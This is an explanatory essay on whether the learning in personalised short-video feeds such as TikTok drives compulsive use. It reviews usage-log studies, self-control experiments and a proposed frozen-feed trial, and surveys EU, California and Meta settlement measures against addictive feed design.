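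Lukoff and colleagues then built an app in which users could switch between a home page of recommendations and one that started with a search box. Forty-six people used three versions for a week each, one with only the recommendation page, one with only the search page and one that let them switch. They generally felt more in control and more satisfied when they could switch, and that version fitted their goals better. This suggests that people can gain control without a worse choice of videos. However, letting users decide when to see recommendations does not show how adaptation affects them once they are watching.

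### What the records of heavy users show

In their TikTok study, Yang and colleagues compared participants' symptoms with records of what they had watched. The 107 participants who donated their data had viewed about 4.2 million videos between them.

| Average | Less likely addicted | Moderately likely | Highly likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing time per day | 50 minutes | 62 minutes | 87 minutes |
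| Length of a session | 8.1 minutes | 7.9 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Time between sessions | About 9 hours | 4 to 5 hours | 4 to 5 hours |
| Viewing between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. | 51% | 50% | 44% |
| Videos watched to the end | 29% | 31% | 29% |

People highly likely to be addicted had sessions hardly longer than anyone else's, but they came back about twice as often as those least likely to be addicted. If adaptation contributes to dependence, it may therefore do so more by bringing people back than by keeping them from leaving. This depends partly on how Yang and colleagues defined a session. They started a new one after any gap of more than about three minutes, so someone who put her phone down to make tea would count as having returned when she picked it up again.

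The highly likely addicted group also did not finish a larger share of their videos. This is weak evidence against the idea that the feed keeps dependent users watching by finding videos they especially like.

The study cannot show what caused the addiction scores, because everyone in it had a personalised feed and there was no comparison group without one. People who already struggle with self-control may open any app more often, and a person who cannot sleep may both watch TikTok at night and score highly for symptoms. Age could also matter, as 17 of the 39 people in the highest group were aged 18 to 24, compared with 7 of the 35 in the lowest.

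How the researchers selected participants also affects what the data can show about quitting. To have enough records, they required activity on at least 90 of the previous 180 days. This excluded 48 volunteers, some of whom may have used TikTok rarely because they had managed to cut down. The researchers' best software for identifying the highest group found only 18 of its 39 members and wrongly included 9 other people.

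For *Can't Stop Scrolling*, Wang, Sukiennik and colleagues worked with a large Chinese platform to link 239 people's survey answers to its logs. They classed 137 of these people as addicted, then used the data to train software to label about 10,000 other users. Those labelled addicted watched for longer, especially at night, and saw a narrower range of videos.

The narrower range would fit the cycle of narrowing that Ge and colleagues proposed, but the larger sample can't confirm it. Wang and colleagues identified features for labelling users, including viewing time, night-time viewing and the number of video categories. If software uses these features to label users as addicted, those users will tend to differ from others on the same features.

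### Measuring habit and self-control apart from enjoyment

A person who loves an app and a person who cannot control her use of it may both spend three hours a day on it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, found a way to tell the difference without relying on a symptom scale. A simplified version of their idea is:

pull of the app now = enjoyment + effect of recent use + temptation

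A 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults used separate treatments to measure habit and temptation. Habit is the effect of recent use. Temptation is the extra pull a user feels when the phone is in their hand but not when they plan the next week.

To measure habit, researchers paid some people to use social media less for three weeks. A drop during those weeks could simply reflect the payments, but use stayed lower after they ended. The apps were as enjoyable as before, so the likely reason is that using them less for three weeks had weakened the habit.

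To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave some people a tool for setting daily limits on their future app use. Nobody paid or required them to use it, but 89 per cent did, and their app use fell and stayed down. They were also willing to pay to keep the tool after the experiment. People who simply enjoy an app have no reason to restrict themselves, so these choices suggest a self-control problem.

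In *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put the results into an economic model and attribute 31 per cent of participants' social media use, or an average of 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems that habit makes worse. The figure was below 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and above an hour for 32 per cent.

These estimates are more convincing than a self-diagnosis of addiction because they are based on what people did when they had a chance to restrict themselves. But Allcott and colleagues use "addiction" to mean a combination of habit and poor self-control, which need not involve serious harm, though both treatments did reduce behaviours such as losing sleep and using a phone for longer than intended. They did not separate adaptive from fixed sources, and their six "platforms" included web browsers but not TikTok.

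The same method could improve the trials on Douyin and TikTok. Suppose that people with personalised feeds plan to watch for 40 minutes a day and actually watch for 70, while people without personalisation plan for 25 and watch for 40. Personalisation would then add 30 minutes of viewing a day. People would have planned 15 of those minutes, probably because the videos were better, and the other 15 would be time beyond their plans. Measuring only viewing time would not separate the two.

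Bao (2025), in *Just One More Clip*, inferred how much people planned to watch from their purchases. An American app sold a drama series in 80 one-minute episodes, which viewers unlocked with tokens. Large packages of tokens were cheaper per episode, so someone who kept buying small ones had probably not expected to watch so much. By this estimate, people who bought at least one package intended to watch for 28 minutes but watched for 51, and they overspent by $5.51 on average.

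A cautious viewer might also buy a small package because she doesn't yet know whether she will like the series. But Bao found that people who were still buying the smallest packages between episodes 40 and 70, when they knew the series well, overspent too.

In Bao's model, temptation makes each of the next few minutes look 18.5 cents more valuable than it is. It extends 6.6 minutes ahead on average, and moves forward as the person watches. If a minute of the drama is really worth 12 cents less to a viewer than whatever else she could be doing, the next one-minute episode still seems worth 6.5 cents more, so she watches it, and then the one after that seems just as attractive. If the episodes were 12 minutes long and her temptation extended seven minutes ahead, she would lose 144 cents of real value by watching the next one, while temptation would add only 7 × 18.5 = 129.5 cents, so she would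 not start it.

Everyone who watched the drama got the same episodes in the same order, yet people watched 82 per cent more than they had apparently planned. Short episodes and a continuing story can therefore cause serious self-control problems even when the content doesn't adapt to the viewer. A personalised feed of short videos might cause many of the same problems even if it stopped learning. Bao also estimates that self-control problems cost American TikTok users $10.2 billion a month. That figure is much less certain, because Bao assumes that free, unconnected videos tempt people as strongly as a story they were paying to finish.

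### Freezing a personalised feed

To isolate adaptation, researchers would need to compare a feed that keeps learning with one that has learned a user's tastes and then stopped. The table shows, with invented viewing times, why comparing a normal feed with popular videos is not enough:

| Feed | Fits her tastes | Reacts to what she does now | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular videos | No | No | 30 |
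| Personalised, then frozen | Yes | No | 50 |
| Personalised and still learning | Yes | Yes | 55 |

A trial that switched off personalisation would show a difference of 25 minutes, but adaptation accounts for only 5 of them. A frozen feed, which no longer adapts but still suits the user's tastes, works like a yoked control.

To freeze a feed, the researchers would have to keep both the company's model and its record of each person's behaviour unchanged. The model uses a person's latest views and skips to choose her next video, so even without retraining, it would still respond if she skipped two baking videos. The feed could still rank newly uploaded videos using the old record, so that she did not run out of new things to watch.

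A frozen feed would get worse as her interests changed, and Masood and colleagues found that interests can change quickly. After a month, the comparison might have the same problem as the existing trials. Researchers could limit this by updating the record every night but never during a session. They could also have each group rate a random sample of their videos. If the ratings stayed equal and the learning feed still kept people up past their planned bedtime, better videos would be an unlikely explanation.

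Another group could have a feed that still learns from what people finish and like, but not from when they leave, how long they stay away or which notifications bring them back. Comparing this feed with a normal one would come closest to measuring adaptation to resistance. The test would be imperfect because a skip can express both boredom and a wish to stop.

The participants should include people who want to cut down, and the researchers should not tell them which feed they have. Each evening, participants could say when they plan to stop. Later, the researchers could ask everyone to give up the app for a week, and could record who went back early, who lost sleep and who tried to stop and failed.

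The same design could show whether the feed's learning caused the lasting rise in late-night use in Luo and colleagues' sleep-reminder trial, because a frozen feed could not adapt to how users responded to the reminders.

The trials on Douyin and TikTok do not show how dependence starts, because they removed personalisation for people who were already used to it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) avoided this limitation on the social network X by switching the algorithmic feed on for people who had been using the chronological one, while switching it off for people who had been using the algorithmic one. To study how dependence on short videos starts, a platform could let its system learn about new users for a week, freeze the feed for half of them and compare the two groups' symptoms a year later.

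Such a trial would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. That is a small number for companies that routinely test changes on millions of users. Independent researchers would need a company's cooperation or their own app, such as the WatchLens platform for video recommendation experiments. If they used their own app, they would also have to persuade people to use it enough to form a habit.

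## How regulators treat adaptive feeds

Regulators have acted without a trial that separates the effects of a feed's learning from those of the quality of its videos. Some measures change only the interface, meaning how and when the app presents videos. Others limit personalisation, so that the choice of videos depends less on who is watching. A few would restrict which of a user's actions the system may learn from when deciding what comes next. Only a restriction on learning could stop a feed from responding to attempts to leave while still letting it match a user's tastes.

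### European findings against TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their design creates, including those from their recommender systems, and to reduce those risks effectively. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the act. The Commission opened an investigation of TikTok in February 2024, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

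On 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the "highly personalised recommender system". The Commission considers TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and its parental controls too demanding for parents. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender. The demand about the recommender is much vaguer than the other two, which concern the interface.

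The Commission also accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend in the app at night and how often people open it. Recommender systems trained to increase retention learn from similar records. Kuaishou's system, for example, learns from the time between visits. TikTok could use its records to find people in difficulty, much as British betting companies have to do with customers' deposits.

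A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

The European Commission issued its third preliminary finding of the year on 6 November, this time on TikTok's recommender, after a July finding on the protection of minors. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even if it is about sadness, isolation or body image. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the full release, in which the Commission objects that pressing "not interested" may not change the feed enough, because the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than the user's request. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to recommend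 videos, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly.

Commission officials told journalists that the button stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, according to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. With help from psychologists and psychiatrists, they had analysed about 20,000 videos, all legal and within TikTok's rules. They are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which also prevents outsiders from checking the results. Kaplan and colleagues' audit found the button more effective, but its accounts rejected their topic consistently. Real users often press the button on one video and watch the next, and a feed that prioritises viewing time would then bring the topic back.

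A ban on using viewing time would restrict learning directly, but it would also cover skips, because a skip is a very short viewing time. If a user swiped past two baking videos after a second each, the feed would have to ignore both swipes. If she saw 200 videos in an evening, liked four and pressed "not interested" on three, the system would have seven signals to learn from instead of 200, so it would learn her tastes, including her dislikes, much more slowly.

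Such a ban might not stop TikTok from learning when she leaves, how long she stays away and which notifications bring her back. It would therefore restrict how TikTok adapts to her tastes more than how it adapts to her attempts to stop using it.

TikTok already uses "dispersion" models to try to avoid showing runs of similar videos on themes that may become harmful through repetition. In its 2025 risk report, it rated the remaining risk from this and related problems as "Medium", partly based on how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that dispersion deals with videos that break no rules, so counting removals cannot show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. She also objects that TikTok measures its user tools by how many people adopt them, not by what they achieve.

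TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate". It can inspect the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators. The findings were still preliminary in mid-November, when Dittmer (2026) wrote in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that TikTok still had to respond formally. In December 2025, the Commission closed another part of the case, on advertising, by making TikTok's commitments binding, so the dispute over the feed could also end in a negotiated redesign.

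The Commission has proposed a KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Read literally, the word "solely" would allow a feed that gave 95 per cent of the weight to watch time and 5 per cent to questionnaire answers.

### California's law on addictive feeds

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's verifiable consent. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* that the term means a personalised stream built from the user's past behaviour. By default, minors' feeds are not personalised and are limited to one hour a day. By 2027, platforms must assess whether a user is a minor.

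SB 976 defines an addictive feed by how it chooses posts, regardless of its effect on people. A feed that learned a girl's tastes last year and then stopped learning therefore counts as addictive, just like one that reacts to every post she skips. The law restricts learning only as part of restricting personalisation in general.

Meta, Google and TikTok asked a federal court to block the main provisions, arguing that they violate free speech. Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August 2026. The companies relied on a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Moody v. NetChoice*, which protects a platform's choices about what content to allow. Davila accepted that a decision to ban videos about self-harm expresses a value. But he called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He reasoned that a platform recommends cat videos because an algorithm predicts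 that the user will watch them, not because its managers think cats are good.

Davila decided that the companies were unlikely to win, but he did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Later in August he again refused to pause the law, as Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports. In September the companies asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, to block it. *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the appeal was still pending on 6 November. Rijo also notes that TikTok already sets a default of 60 minutes a day for users under 18, so the bigger change for TikTok is the need for parental consent.

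### What Meta has to change

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to pay $375 million after finding that it had knowingly damaged children's mental health and hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on its services. On 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and adopt a list of safety measures. Less than three weeks later, Meta settled a separate case with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, without admitting wrongdoing.

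| | New Mexico order | Settlement with the states |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $567 million | $12 billion, rising to about $17 billion if rivals accept similar terms |
| Default time limit for under-18s | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day, which only a parent can change |
| Other limits | Warnings and restrictions on AI chatbots | No access from midnight to 6 a.m., no push notifications in school hours, prompts to pause |
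| The feed's algorithm | No change | Teenagers can switch to a chronological feed |

The New Mexico terms come from *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026), which also reports that Meta has no deadline for introducing the measures and plans to appeal. Judge Biedscheid concluded that Meta's platforms were a substantial cause of the state's youth mental health crisis. But *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars*, by the blogger rawveg (2026), quotes a one-sentence paragraph of the order in which the judge grants no relief on "the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms".

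*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the agreement lets teenagers switch to a non-personalised feed, but it does not restrict infinite scroll. An independent auditor gets access to Meta's staff, systems and data, but its recommendations are not binding and the public is unlikely to see its reports. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations, Meta will tighten the daily limit and extend the night-time block.

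TikTok settled with Alabama in September on similar but weaker terms, according to *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026). European officials told journalists that this agreement "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own case does.

Most of these terms limit time, so nobody has to prove what keeps a teenager watching. A two-hour limit protects her whether the cause is an adaptive feed, a continuing story or habit. But it does nothing for a girl who meant to watch for 20 minutes and stayed for 90, and the feed can still learn how to keep her for the extra 70.

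Commentators have compared Meta's settlement with the one American cigarette companies signed in 1998. Shahid (2026), in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, rejects the comparison, partly because Meta's algorithms, unlike cigarettes, keep evolving. This makes rules difficult to draft, because a company barred from using viewing time could train its system on replays or pauses instead and produce much the same feed.

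### Free speech, useful feeds and weak evidence

Davila's distinction between moderation and personalisation is hard to apply because many feeds combine predicted engagement with deliberate aims such as variety, which look more like editorial choices. If the appeals court accepts the distinction, a company could strengthen its case by putting more human judgement into its rankings, which might be a good thing.

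A mirror of the user's interests is also a poor description of a feed trained to keep people watching. In the earlier bedtime example, the system chose a cliffhanger because cliffhangers kept people watching when they were about to leave, not because the user was especially interested in them. California's own argument on appeal is also hard to reconcile with that description. In MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026), the state's attorney general calls personalised feeds "habit-forming, addictive" and harmful to children.

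Keller thinks the settlements let governments get around the US constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech. A state can get a company to agree to changes that a court might not let it require by law, and the users whose feeds change, including children, have no real chance to object. The money makes this worse by giving Alabama a financial interest in other states' decisions. Alabama gets $116.2 million from TikTok now and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with the company.

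Reducing personalisation also has a downside for users. In a study by Dekker and colleagues, people felt more in control of TikTok with a less personalised feed but enjoyed it less. California lets parents restore personalisation, which helps teenagers whose parents are willing and able to complete the consent process. It is less helpful to a teenager who relies on her feed for a subject she does not want to discuss at home.

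Critics of these measures are right that the evidence on addiction is weak. The Commission claims only that TikTok's features "may" lead to compulsive behaviour. In one TikTok trial, turning off personalisation reduced problematic use but did not measurably improve mental health. Nobody has tested on real users whether a feed that keeps learning is worse than one that has stopped learning.

The evidence of harm required depends on the rule. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission has to show that TikTok did not properly assess the risk of its feed making users dependent, or did too little about that risk. It does not have to prove that the feed has made anyone dependent. Ignoring night-time use by minors would be a failure of assessment even if the feed turned out to be harmless. SB 976 restricts the feeds of all minors in advance, so justifying it requires stronger evidence that personalisation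 harms them.

Companies may already have some of the missing evidence. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had withheld measures against repetitive, harmful content from about a tenth of its users as a control group. One of them was a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022. Comparing this group with other users could show the measures' average effect, although a single death cannot show what they would have done. Regulators could require companies to hand over the results of such experiments, which would be less intrusive than telling them how to rank videos.

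### What a fixed-odds rule for feeds would forbid

Britain does not let an online casino change a game's odds during play, and even Nevada does not let a machine adjust to how much players have recently won or lost. Part of the reason is fairness, since players should get the odds they were promised. The rules take little away from players, who don't need the machine to use any information about them. Inspectors can also check compliance by comparing millions of results with the stated odds.

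A feed has no stated odds, so a regulator would first have to decide what must stay fixed:

| Rule | Matches her tastes | Obeys "Not Interested" | Can adapt to her leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the same videos | No | No | No |
| The feed learns only between sessions | Yes, with a delay | From the next session | Yes, with a delay |
| The feed may not learn from departures, absences or ignored notifications | Yes | At once | Much less easily |

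The strictest rule would ban a feed from adapting to a user's behaviour, making it most like a slot machine, but the feed then couldn't respond to what users ask for. A man who has given up betting on football could press "Not Interested" on every betting video and still get just as many, because showing him fewer would mean changing how the feed chooses videos based on his behaviour. The ban would therefore need an exception for explicit requests. SB 976 has one for users who expressly ask to block or see less of particular posts or creators, but it is less clear that this covers a whole topic.

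An exception of this kind still lets the feed select what replaces the rejected video. Suppose the woman in the bedtime example presses the button on a baking video. The feed removes baking, but if it maximises watching, it will show her the cliffhanger next instead of a travel video. It can stop showing her baking and still make it harder for her to go to bed.

Withholding data on when users leave would not fully prevent this. A system trained on which videos people finish will learn that cliffhangers do well late at night, even without data on who was trying to leave. A regulator would also have to restrict what the operator rewards, for instance by requiring that late-night recommendations count as successful only if users are still glad of them the next day. Inspectors would then need to see how the company trains its system, whereas the Commission's officials said they could investigate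 repetitive content without the exact algorithm.

Notifications would be an easier place to start. A rule could forbid companies from notifying users because they have stayed away, while allowing messages from friends and reminders users have asked for. Users would lose very little that they want, and an inspector could check a company's records to see whether a day without the app had made a notification more likely.
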